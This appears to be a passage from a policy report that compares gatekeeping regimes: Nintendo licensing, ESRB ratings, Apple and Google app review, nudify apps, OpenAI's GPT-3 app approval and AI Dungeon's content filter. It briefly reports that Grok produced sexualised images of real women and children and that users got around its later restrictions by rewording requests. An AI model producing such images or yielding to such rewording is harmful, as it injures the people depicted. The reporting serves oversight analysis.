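Nintendo's success had several possible causes, so it is weaker evidence that its controls worked than is often assumed. Madanamootoo credits its licensing and quality control with leading the recovery, and notes that by 1989 sales had passed their old peak. But Nintendo also had a newer console and some extremely popular games of its own. It published about half of the NES games that sold at least a million copies, and its screening of other companies did not contribute to the success of those games.

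Yamauchi's account of the crash also suited Nintendo's business. It gave Nintendo a respectable reason to control outside developers, whom he blamed for ruining Atari, and those controls brought in fees and kept games scarce enough to sell at high prices. His account may still be right, but it needs better support than Nintendo's own explanation.

Some evidence points the other way. Mailland counts *Super Sprint* and *Ms. Pac-Man* among the hits that Atari Games released for the NES without Nintendo's approval, so a game could be popular without the seal. Nintendo also relaxed its licence terms in the early 1990s, and the market did not collapse again. But by then shops and publishers had learned from the 1983 collapse, so this doesn't show that the limit was useless earlier.

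Exclusivity may have slightly improved game quality. Cennamo, Ozalp and Kretschmer studied games released on several consoles and found that quality dropped less on a technically complex console when the game reached it after a delay. A two-year wait would give a publisher time to adapt a game. But they did not study Nintendo's clause, and a publisher can choose to wait without a contract requiring it.

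The licence may still have led to a real improvement. A convincing test would compare similar games made under different rules, but Nintendo introduced its limit, its content rules and its new console to North America at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Tengen, Accolade and the antitrust cases

Atari Games, a company formed in the break-up of the original Atari, tried to bypass Nintendo's lock. In 1986 its engineers peeled layers off the chips and examined them under a microscope, but they couldn't work out the code. The company took a licence in December 1987 and kept trying.

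In early 1988 Atari Games' lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES program, claiming that the company needed it to defend itself in a lawsuit that did not in fact exist. With the copy, Atari Games' engineers finally understood the lock and built their own key, called Rabbit. The company then sold unlicensed NES games through its subsidiary Tengen.

Atari Games sued Nintendo over its business practices in December 1988, and Nintendo sued for infringement the following year. The trial court ordered Atari Games to stop using Nintendo's program, and the appeals court upheld the order in September 1992. Judge Rader pointed out that Rabbit contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had removed from its key chip in 1987. An engineer working independently would not have needed them. The two companies settled in 1994, and Atari Games paid damages and licence fees.

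Rader nevertheless agreed that a company may copy a program to learn how it works, provided it has a lawful copy and copies no more than it needs. A month later another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Sega v. Accolade*. The game publisher Accolade had considered a licence from Sega, Nintendo's main rival, but decided against it because Sega insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Accolade then studied Sega's lock and made compatible cartridges without permission. The court sided with Accolade and welcomed the growth in independently designed games, although Nintendo had presented much the same growth as the danger its own lock was meant to prevent.

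A court victory did not guarantee that shops would stock a company's games. Other companies also found ways past Nintendo's chip, but had trouble getting retailers to carry their games.

Nintendo did fairly well in the antitrust cases. Atari Corporation, a separate company from Atari Games, accused it of trying to monopolise the market and lost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Nintendo of fixing prices with retailers. Nintendo settled without admitting wrongdoing, paying $5 million in legal costs and offering past customers millions of $5 coupons. The FTC case concerned retail prices and did not affect Nintendo's power to approve games.

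Nintendo eased its licence terms anyway, partly to avoid further accusations of monopoly. Sega's console was also attracting developers, which forced more concessions. An AI provider's lock is harder to break than Nintendo's because the model runs on the provider's computers, where outsiders can't take the chips apart to study them. But developers rarely need to break it. Atari Games had no other way to reach people who owned an NES, while a toymaker can switch to another company's model and sell to the same families.

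### An independent board takes over the ratings

Competition also weakened Nintendo's content rules. In 1993 Nintendo had the blood removed from its version of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. Sega let players restore the blood with a code, and its version sold better. A strict certifier can lose business to a lenient competitor in the same way, except that here customers knew exactly what Sega was offering.

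In December 1993 the US Senate held hearings on violent video games, and senators threatened to legislate if the industry did not produce a rating system. The industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994. The ESRB assigns games age categories, such as M (Mature) for ages 17 and older, and adds short descriptions of their content.

The ESRB now judges what is in a game, the console makers refuse games without a rating, and shops decide whether to sell an M-rated game to a child. Publishers pay the ESRB, so it has some of the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies. But a publisher that dislikes its rating can't take the game to a more lenient board, because the console makers require an ESRB rating for games sold in America. It can remove some content and apply again, which at least changes the game.

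AI providers could copy this arrangement. A provider could refuse to supply its model for any children's toy that lacked a rating from an independent laboratory. It would then not need expertise in child development or have to judge whether its own customer had passed. The rule would work much better if all the large providers adopted it, since a toymaker could otherwise take an unrated toy to a provider that hadn't.

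### What the undercover shoppers found

A rating protects children only if somebody acts on it. From 2000, the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy M-rated games.

| Survey | Shoppers able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| Mid-2000s | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The first figure comes from Techdirt's *If Your Kid's Playing M-Rated Games, You Can't Blame The Retailer* (2013), and the next two come from the FTC. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports that the 2008 survey covered 253 stores. With a sample of that size, chance could move the result by about five percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the fall since 2000.

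Ratings alone can't explain the fall either, because games already carried M ratings in 2000. Shops changed how they enforced the ratings. The FTC (2009) reports that most of the retailers in the 2009 survey belonged to an ESRB council that sent undercover shoppers to its members twice a year. In the mid-2000s survey, national chains sold M-rated games to 35 percent of the survey's shoppers, compared with 63 percent at regional and local sellers.

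The FTC also named the chains. In 2009 Toys "R" Us sold games to 44 percent of the shoppers, by far the worst result, while GameStop and Target turned away about nine in ten. CGMagazine's *Study* reports that the figure for Toys "R" Us fell to 10 percent in the next survey, in 2010. Embarrassment may have helped, but the chain also had the most room to improve and might have done better anyway. AI providers don't yet face a comparable test, repeated with the same method and with results published for each company by name.

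Game shops also did better than sellers of other entertainment. In the survey published in 2013, the FTC found that 24 percent of the young shoppers could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, and nearly a third could buy an R-rated DVD. ESRB (2013) congratulated the retailers on the results. The surveys support its claim that shops take the ratings seriously, but they don't measure whether the ratings are right. They also leave out children who play a game that a parent or older brother bought.

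Critics have focused on how the ESRB rates games. Its raters have traditionally relied on publishers to describe a game's contents and supply footage of the most extreme scenes, since finishing a long game can take dozens of hours. In 2005 players found a sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that its makers had disabled but left on the disc. The ESRB changed the rating from M to Adults Only, and large shops stopped selling that version. The ESRB then began requiring publishers to also disclose hidden content.

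Critics also object to the Adults Only rating. Console makers and most large shops refuse games that carry it, so a label meant to inform adults works almost as a ban. Publishers cut scenes to avoid the rating, so adults can't decide for themselves whether to see them.

The ESRB warns buyers of online games that it does not rate players' interactions with each other. It can examine the scenes a publisher wrote, but it can't know what players will say to each other later. A talking AI toy presents the same problem, because most of its conversation doesn't exist yet when the rater examines it. A laboratory could ask the toy thousands of questions and report how often it failed, but it couldn't describe in advance what the toy would say, as the ESRB describes a game's contents.

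## App review at Apple and Google

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, as console makers do with games, but on a much larger scale. Apple's App Store held about 2.2 million apps in 2025. Outside the few places where the law requires Apple to allow alternatives, iPhone owners get nearly all their apps from that store, so a developer whose app is rejected can't reach almost all iPhone users. Android users can also install apps from other stores and websites, though most people use Google Play. These two stores are the closest existing example for an AI provider considering approving apps before launch.

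### From submission to listing

A developer sends Apple a finished app with a description, screenshots and answers to questions that determine its age rating. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require a demo account and live servers, so the reviewer can try every feature. Automated systems scan the app, then a person checks it against rules on safety, performance, business, design and law.

Some of the rules are exact, such as the requirement that a drug dosage calculator come from the drug's manufacturer, a hospital or another approved body. Others leave much to the reviewer's judgment. Apple rejects whatever it believes is "over the line" and expects developers to know when they have crossed it.

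Apple says in *App Review*, a guide for developers, that it reviews 90 percent of submissions in less than 24 hours. A developer whose app fails can discuss the problem with the reviewer, fix it and resubmit, or appeal to an internal board.

Updates go through the same two steps, and Apple keeps monitoring apps after it approves them. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), published under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes tools that look for malware and for apps that change their function after approval. Other tools scan customers' reviews for signs of problems. A person then decides whether to remove the app.

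Apple can see much less of what happens inside an app, including the content that makes up most of a chatbot. In *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment for the EU, Apple acknowledges that it cannot monitor in-app content that might be defamatory or offensive, so it requires developers to let users report it.

Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes in Google Play and repeats checks after publication. It now uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns faster. It also verifies developers' identities and warns them of common mistakes before they submit. A separate program, Play Protect, scans apps on Android phones, including those installed from outside the store.

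### Two million rejections

Apple rejects a little under a quarter of developers' submissions. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and the 2024 figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,931,400 | 2,093,244 |
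| Share rejected | 24.9% | 23.0% |

Few of these rejections concern safety. In 2025 Apple cited its performance rules, which cover crashes, missing information, misleading descriptions and hidden features, about 1.35 million times. It cited its safety rules about 151,000 times, in roughly 7 percent of rejections. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. The total of about two million rejections therefore mostly measures unfinished or badly described software rather than dangerous apps.

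Apple removed 166,899 apps from its App Store in 2025. It attributed 90,608 of these removals to fraud, 72,271 to its design rules (mainly outdated apps), and 360 to its rules against sexual content. According to AppleInsider, Apple removed almost 59,000 apps in 2025 for "bait and switch", showing reviewers one product and giving users another.

Developers worldwide appealed against 26,305 app removals, and Apple restored 423 of the apps, fewer than 2 in 100. Apple says most of the appeals concern fraud or illegality. But in the EU, in the first half of 2026, Apple changed its decision in 32 percent of 828 complaints about removals or reduced visibility, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication that cites Apple's latest filing. Apple reversed only 8 of 370 account suspensions or terminations. The EU complaints probably include some about deleted customer reviews, so they aren't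 comparable with the worldwide appeals, but they show how much a success rate depends on what a company counts.

Apple had 596 people moderating apps, advertisements and customer reviews in mid-2025, and 687, including 77 contractors, by June 2026. If the 596 had shared 2025's 9.1 million submissions equally and done nothing else, each would have handled about 66 per working day, or one every seven minutes. CNBC reported in 2019 that reviewers had quotas of 50 to 100 apps a day, so the estimate is probably close. A reviewer can notice in seven minutes that an app crashes, but can't discover that a toy's filters weaken after half an hour of conversation, as PIRG found with talking toys.

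In 2025, Google blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its rules and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It had blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023 and 2.36 million in 2024, according to the German technology site heise online. Google credits the drop to measures that deter bad developers. That may be right, but the number would also fall if Google's checks had got worse. Google's announcement doesn't give the number of submissions or estimate how many rule-breaking apps got through, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

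### How much gets past the reviewers

Apple doesn't publish the share of approved apps that are harmful, which would be the most useful figure. It doesn't even publish the error rates of its automated tools, on the grounds that people make the final decisions, so outsiders have had to estimate what the reviewers miss.

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 after the game was removed from the App Store for bypassing Apple's payment system. At the trial in 2021, Epic produced internal messages from Apple executives. In 2012 Phil Schiller, who oversaw the store, had found an obvious imitation of a popular game at the top of the free chart and asked colleagues whether anyone was "minding the store". Eric Friedman, who led an anti-fraud team, had compared app review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. The messages show that people inside Apple shared its critics'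 doubts about app review, though Epic's lawyers naturally picked the most embarrassing ones and some were years old.

In June 2021 the Washington Post examined the 1,000 top-earning apps in the App Store and judged 18 to be scams. The research firm Appfigures estimated that customers had spent $48 million on those 18 apps. They made up under 2 percent of the list, but they were among the most visible apps in the store, and Apple had taken its commission on their sales.

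Google's store is better documented because researchers can compare it with other sources of Android apps. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) analyzed records from 12 million devices that ran a security company's software. Google Play was the largest source of unwanted apps, which include malware and milder nuisances such as aggressive advertising. It supplied 67 percent of unwanted installations and 87 percent of all installations. It was also the safest source, since about 0.6 percent of its installations were unwanted, compared with 3.2 percent from other app stores.

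This is decent evidence that vetting helps, although the stores also differ in which developers and customers they attract. It is more informative than Google's statement that Play Protect found 27 million new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025, because Google doesn't report how many harmless apps came from the same places.

Reviewers appear to check developers' own statements much less carefully. Since late 2020 Apple has shown privacy labels for apps, which developers fill in themselves. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues opened 1,687 iPhone apps and, without touching anything, recorded the data they sent. At least 276, about one in six, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because many apps collect data only once somebody uses them. Customers who see a label in Apple's store could easily assume that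 Apple has verified it.

### What review does to developers

Review delays are now a small problem for most developers, but unpredictable decisions are a larger one. In June 2020 Apple approved an email app called Hey, then rejected a bug-fix update because Hey sold subscriptions only on its own website. Apple now lets developers release bug fixes while they resolve other violations, unless there is a legal or safety concern.

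Vague rules can also block reasonable products. In *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of an AI app for trying on outfits says Apple rejected it for objectionable content. The developer had told users to upload only their own photos and had designed the app to use only the front camera. Apple may have had good reasons that the developer doesn't mention. Still, Apple approved other apps that undressed people on request, so its reviewers probably reject some acceptable apps as well as approving harmful ones.

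Apple charges a commission of up to 30 percent on digital purchases, and small developers generally pay 15 percent. The commission lowers the return on building an app, but its effect on the number of apps is hard to measure because most developers have faced the same rate from the start.

Developers also worry that a store owner will copy their apps, since it can see what sells and what is coming. The evidence is mixed. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found that Android developers worked less on apps that Google seemed likely to compete with and charged more for them, and some moved their effort to other apps. But *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude, Mithas and Heinzl, 2018), which used data on 6,620 apps, found that when Google launched its own photo app in 2015, rival photo apps became 9.6 percent more likely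 to release a major update than similar apps in other categories. The paper attributed this to growing consumer interest in photo apps.

Developers have the same worry about AI providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell chatbots that compete with their customers' tutoring and writing apps, and a review before launch would show them a competitor's product early. A provider that wanted developers to submit to review would need to keep the findings from its own product teams.

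In *Updates Management in Mobile Applications* (2019), Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo followed the top 1,000 apps in five European countries. Updates increased downloads in Apple's store but not in Google's, which they linked to Google's weaker quality control at the time. If that's right, review made updates more valuable to honest developers. But Apple's customers also differed from Google's, and the study couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

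### Apple as judge and competitor

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided most of Epic's case in Apple's favour in September 2021. But she found that the store's operating margin was above 75 percent and that Apple had set its commission without regard to the cost of running the store. She also ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In April 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order, partly by charging a 27 percent commission on purchases customers made after following a link out of an app.

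The European Commission judged the same kind of rule more harshly. In March 2024 it fined Apple, which sells its own music service, more than €1.8 billion for stopping competing services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Keeping listeners unaware of a lower price does not seem to protect them.

Apple tells its critics that having a single, supervised way to install apps on the iPhone keeps out malware and fraud, and that human reviewers catch tricks that automated scans miss. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, testified in the Epic case that the Mac, where users can install programs from anywhere, had more malware than Apple found acceptable. The judge accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple's restrictions and ruled that Epic had not proved a less restrictive system would work as well. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 2023.

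The Android results support Apple's argument that vetting reduces unwanted apps, which were much rarer in Google's store, the one with the most checks. But Google achieved this on phones that also accept other stores, so good vetting doesn't seem to require a monopoly on distribution or the power to forbid developers from mentioning a price.

AI providers risk enforcing safety rules and commercial rules through the same process. Apple's reviewers could block Hey's update over payments just as they would block malware. If a provider's approval covered both, a developer could not be sure whether the provider had refused an app to protect users or to protect its own income.

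### Europe separates the security check from the store

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on companies that control access to large numbers of customers. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from other stores. Apple later allowed downloads from developers' websites too, and Japan now also has alternative stores. Apple challenged the act's application to its store and operating system and lost in court in July 2026.

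Apple still checks every app in these alternative stores through a process called notarisation, which combines an automated scan with human review but uses a shorter list of rules. As the guidelines stood in April 2026, an app had to describe itself accurately, contain no hidden features, protect users' data and avoid causing physical harm. Apple's rules against pornography and its main requirements for moderating users' posts did not apply. The company that runs the alternative store decides those matters.

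In February 2025 the app store AltStore PAL listed a pornography app that had passed Apple's notarisation, and advertised it as the first such app Apple had approved. Apple objected that it did not approve of the app and had only been obliged to let it through. Both descriptions were partly fair, because Apple had checked the app for some dangers and deliberately ignored others. A model provider that checked apps only for certain dangers, such as help with weapons, would face the same misunderstanding unless it stated clearly on its certificate what it had not checked.

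According to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Apple decided in October that its ban on apps that aid human trafficking or exploit children would also cover alternative distribution.

Europe's arrangement has had modest results so far. Several alternative stores opened, including one from Epic, but Setapp Mobile closed its store in February 2026 and blamed complex and changing business terms. Apple initially charged developers on its new EU terms €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million, even for installations from other stores. Apple therefore applied narrower safety rules to outside apps but still earned income from them. The effect on users' safety is harder to judge, but a count of unwanted apps per thousand installations from each store, like the one for Android, would help.

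### Apps that undress people

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Apple's and Google's app stores already had rules against them at the start of 2026. Google banned apps that claim to undress people, even as a joke, and Apple banned overtly sexual material in general.

In January the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates technology companies, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "undress" and tested the apps it found on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. TTP's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store, including 38 in both, that could show a clothed woman nude or scantily dressed. One of them, DreamFace, which the App Store rated suitable for nine-year-olds, produced a topless video from a single typed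 request.

After TTP supplied its list, Apple told CNBC it had removed 28 of the apps, while TTP counted 27. Google removed 31. Other developers got a chance to fix their apps. Bizo Mobile's dress-up app had produced a nude image behind a warning that users could dismiss. The company strengthened its Android filters the day it replied to TTP.

Many of these apps had legitimate functions, such as animating a photo or swapping two friends' faces. A reviewer who tried only the advertised function would have seen nothing wrong. To catch the problem, Apple and Google would have had to try to misuse the apps, as TTP did. This kind of test matters more for AI apps than for ordinary software, because one text box can give access to thousands of unlisted functions.

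Such apps remained in the stores after the removals. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, a follow-up from April, describes how the stores' search functions and advertising directed people to them, including 31 rated suitable for minors. In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports. Apple then removed several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

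The Tech Transparency Project's third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (19 October 2026), identifies 135 nudify apps that accounts for a 13-year-old could download. TTP created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two at each store, one with parental controls on and one without. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on developers' own answers. Privacy labels have the same weakness, but with less serious consequences.

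The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals cover all uses of the apps, including a lot of harmless photo editing. Jenna Sherman, a campaigner, describes the $3.9 billion as money Apple and Google made. If it is what customers paid, a commission of at most 30 percent would give the stores no more than about $1.2 billion. TTP found 64 different apps in January and 135 in October, but it searched differently each time, so the increase doesn't mean the problem doubled.

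Apple announced new rules on 16 October, three days after TTP asked it for comment. According to Rechsteiner (2026), *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, apps must now actively prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Another new rule, 2.5.19, lets Apple expel developers who hide such a function until after approval. But Apple had already banned hidden features and threatened to expel developers who cheated the review. The clearer wording may help honest developers, but anyone hiding such a function was already breaking the old rules.

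Within three weeks, journalists exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like ordinary tools but revealed a deepfake generator after installation. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

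In each of these cases, the stores, like OpenAI with FoloToy, acted after outsiders had done the testing. Apple and Google also remove some such apps on their own initiative, and those removals rarely make the news. But TTP's method was simple and needed few resources, and either company could have run the same searches every week.

TTP also found that the removed apps kept working on its test phones, because removing an app from a store only stops new downloads. A model provider could disable the function on every phone at once, unless the app used an open-weight model.

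### Grok stays in the stores

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, and posted them on X, Musk's social network. EPIC, a privacy group unrelated to Epic Games, cites an estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued, in a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores keep users safe. Both apps stayed available. In TTP's January test, a search for "nudify" in the App Store returned an ad for another undressing app, followed by Grok.

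Apple had been pressing xAI in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the reply Apple sent the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that X and Grok both broke its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then judged that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. After more changes, Apple approved a version of Grok that it considered substantially improved.

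xAI restricted image editing to paying subscribers, limited the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. Apple's threat probably contributed, but regulators in several countries had opened investigations at the same time. NBC also found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests.

Apple was more patient with Grok than with the 27 or 28 apps it removed that month, although it also warned some smaller developers. This made some sense because Grok has many harmless uses and millions of users who would have lost it. Apple also had a reason to avoid a fight with Musk. Associated Press' *Musk says he’s suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) reports that he threatened in August 2025 to sue Apple for not featuring his apps. Removing Grok would have strengthened his complaint. Because Apple kept its warning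 secret, parents and other users had no sign during those weeks that an app still in the store was failing its review.

Grok was still in both stores on 3 December, when *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) criticised the two companies for keeping it. xAI makes both the app and its model, so no separate model provider could have cut Grok off. Apple and Google were the only outside companies in a position to keep the app off people's phones.

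## OpenAI's approval of apps in 2020–2021 and identity-checked access since

Between 2020 and October 2022, OpenAI reviewed apps built on GPT-3 before they launched, much as Apple reviews apps. GPT-3 is a text-generating model that OpenAI began offering to outside developers in June 2020. This review process is probably the closest a large AI provider has come to certifying its customers' products, although approval was private between OpenAI and the developer.

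### Getting an app approved

Developers first had to join a waiting list. OpenAI vetted them before they could experiment with GPT-3, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) explains. Those it admitted could build an app but couldn't share it widely without approval. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a guide for programmers, OpenAI counted an app as live once more than five people, including colleagues, received text from it. A developer who went past five people without approval could lose access immediately, perhaps permanently.

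To get approval, a developer filled in OpenAI's review form, and OpenAI usually replied within two business days. The developer had to explain what the app did, who would use it, how much text a user could enter, how much the app could return and what safeguards it had. OpenAI also wanted a video of up to two minutes for each feature, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The video was a sensible idea, but the developer chose the bad input, and few would have chosen one that their app handled badly.

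OpenAI worried most about open-ended apps, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. In its 2020 FAQ, OpenAI listed ways to make such an app safer, such as keeping it to one topic, limiting the length of its answers, filtering them or having a person check them.

*Structured access* (2022), a paper on offering AI models through controlled services, describes how OpenAI decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow. OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, did not allow spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A general chatbot was unwelcome, but one that answered only maths questions would probably have been acceptable. The developer could keep it to maths by inserting each question into a fixed template before sending it to GPT-3. OpenAI could then monitor the prompts and, in theory, notice if the chatbot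 became more open-ended than the developer had promised, whereas Apple has no comparable view of what happens inside an app after approval.

The rules changed often. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for uses it judged case by case. According to an answer on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, OpenAI refused open-ended conversation because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice.

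One developer complained in another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, that new chatbot rules prohibited an app that was already halfway through development. The developer suspected that OpenAI banned non-platonic replies mainly to avoid bad publicity. Someone else in the thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters and found that it repeatedly described racist words as not racist. OpenAI clearly had reason to worry about chatbots, but it was also asking developers to invest before they knew the standard. In the theory of certification, a certifier raises quality only if it commits to its standard first.

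### Why OpenAI stopped reviewing apps

OpenAI removed the waiting list on 18 November 2021, citing better safeguards, including a free content filter and newer models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed apps before launch, and it tightened its content rules by banning adult content because its systems couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

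OpenAI ended the review in stages. From 25 October 2022, developers still submitted their apps but no longer had to wait for approval if they followed the rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register apps and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks after that, it released ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had earlier refused to let developers build.

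OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the best explanation for the change. OpenAI's staff had written their rules expecting misleading political content and malware. They went on to stop hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A reviewer can't ask a developer about a form of abuse nobody has thought of, so this experience was a good reason to put more effort into monitoring.

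OpenAI also tested its limit on the length of GPT-3's output, which it had set because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long, misleading articles. It let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the limit had little effect on policy violations. Short posts that make misleading content look popular now seemed the greater danger. This is useful evidence against the limit, although OpenAI gave no figures, and customers picked for a trial may have been better behaved than most.

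The newer models were less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, and developers strongly preferred them. Apps benefited even if their developers would have written a poor safeguards section on the form.

Product review may still have been useful, since better monitoring for spam doesn't reveal whether a homework app gives children wrong answers. OpenAI wrote that its overall approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but it didn't publish how many apps it had refused or whether approved apps caused fewer problems than they would have without review.

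There were also business reasons to stop. By November 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using the API. If 20,000 of them had each submitted one app a year, OpenAI would have had to review about 80 every working day. OpenAI also faced competition. VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* describes how the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a model of similar size that developers could try without waiting for OpenAI. OpenAI did not mention competition in its announcement, but a provider is more likely to lose customers over a waiting list once they can go elsewhere.

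### AI Dungeon and the filter that blocked hugs

AI Dungeon is an extremely open-ended text adventure game made by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. The player types an action, such as opening a door, and a language model writes what happens next. Simonite (2021) reports in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and promoted the game in its marketing.

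In early 2021 it emerged that players were using the game to create sexual stories about children. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* credits the discovery to a new monitoring system at OpenAI, while according to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude noticed published stories of this kind and approached OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such stories. Latitude supported the change but disagreed with OpenAI about how to enforce it.

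Latitude says OpenAI told it to build its own filter very quickly or accept OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude found OpenAI's filters too restrictive and rushed to build its own, fearing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down. It switched on a test version on 26 April without telling players, who started getting the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

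The filter often misfired. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that one player posted a screenshot in which the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word appeared. The same player told Vice that the filter had stopped a mother in another story from hugging her children goodbye before work.

A fairly accurate filter can still flag mostly innocent passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 passages breaks the rule, and that the filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 passages it would catch 90 violations and flag 999 innocent passages, or about 11 mistakes for every correct flag. The harm from a mistake depends on what happens after the flag. Latitude used the first version of the filter to ban players automatically,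 and some lost their accounts without having broken the rule.

Other players lost theirs over text that the game had written. Players found unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used to adapt its model. Latitude removed this material and retrained the model, but the problem continued, and Latitude blamed similar material in OpenAI's underlying model. OpenAI had therefore required Latitude to police content that OpenAI's own model had partly caused.

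OpenAI also required human review of players' stories, including private ones. Players objected, and Latitude ended this manual moderation in August 2021. A worse breach of privacy had occurred in May, when someone posted about 100 passages from players' stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude had not known that OpenAI was sharing its players' stories with outside labellers. Latitude was slow to tell players about the leak, partly because its lawyers advised waiting and partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements.

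This is Latitude's account, and Latitude had reason to spread the blame. But checking apps carries a privacy risk that a count of bad apps blocked would leave out. Anyone who checks an AI app thoroughly has to read what people say to it, and each additional reader could leak those conversations.

### How Latitude and its players moved on

In August 2021 the two companies reached a compromise. If a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game now sent it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Techdirt notes that these models were slower. Latitude continued to apply its own content rules, so players still weren't allowed to write about abusing children.

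Latitude soon switched its main provider to AI21 Labs, which says that OpenAI was not aligned with Latitude's vision for the game. AI21 also had its own restrictions. Its *Responsible use* forbids automated Twitter posts unless a person checks each one, and requires developers to tell users that a machine wrote the text.

Latitude added two open-weight models, Mixtral and MythoMax, in December 2023, according to its *AI Versions and Updates*. It later offered ChatGPT to subscribers as well, so its break with OpenAI wasn't permanent. But OpenAI could no longer threaten the whole game, because a player whose story broke OpenAI's rules could switch to another model.

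Some players left for NovelAI, a writing service that launched within days of Latitude's filter and encrypted its users' stories. It began with open-weight models from the research group EleutherAI, so no model provider could cut it off. Its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, reported while advertising its own services that NovelAI quickly gained 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 paying subscribers, but didn't count how many had come from AI Dungeon. OpenAI's demand still helped create a market for a competitor that OpenAI couldn't monitor.

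AI Dungeon now does less checking of private stories. Latitude says it never moderates unpublished content. Instead, the game generates several possible replies and shows one that passes its filter. This is better for players whose characters have children, but nobody reads the private stories, so it is unknown whether the filter prevents as much abusive material as the earlier checks did.

### Project December and the monitoring tool

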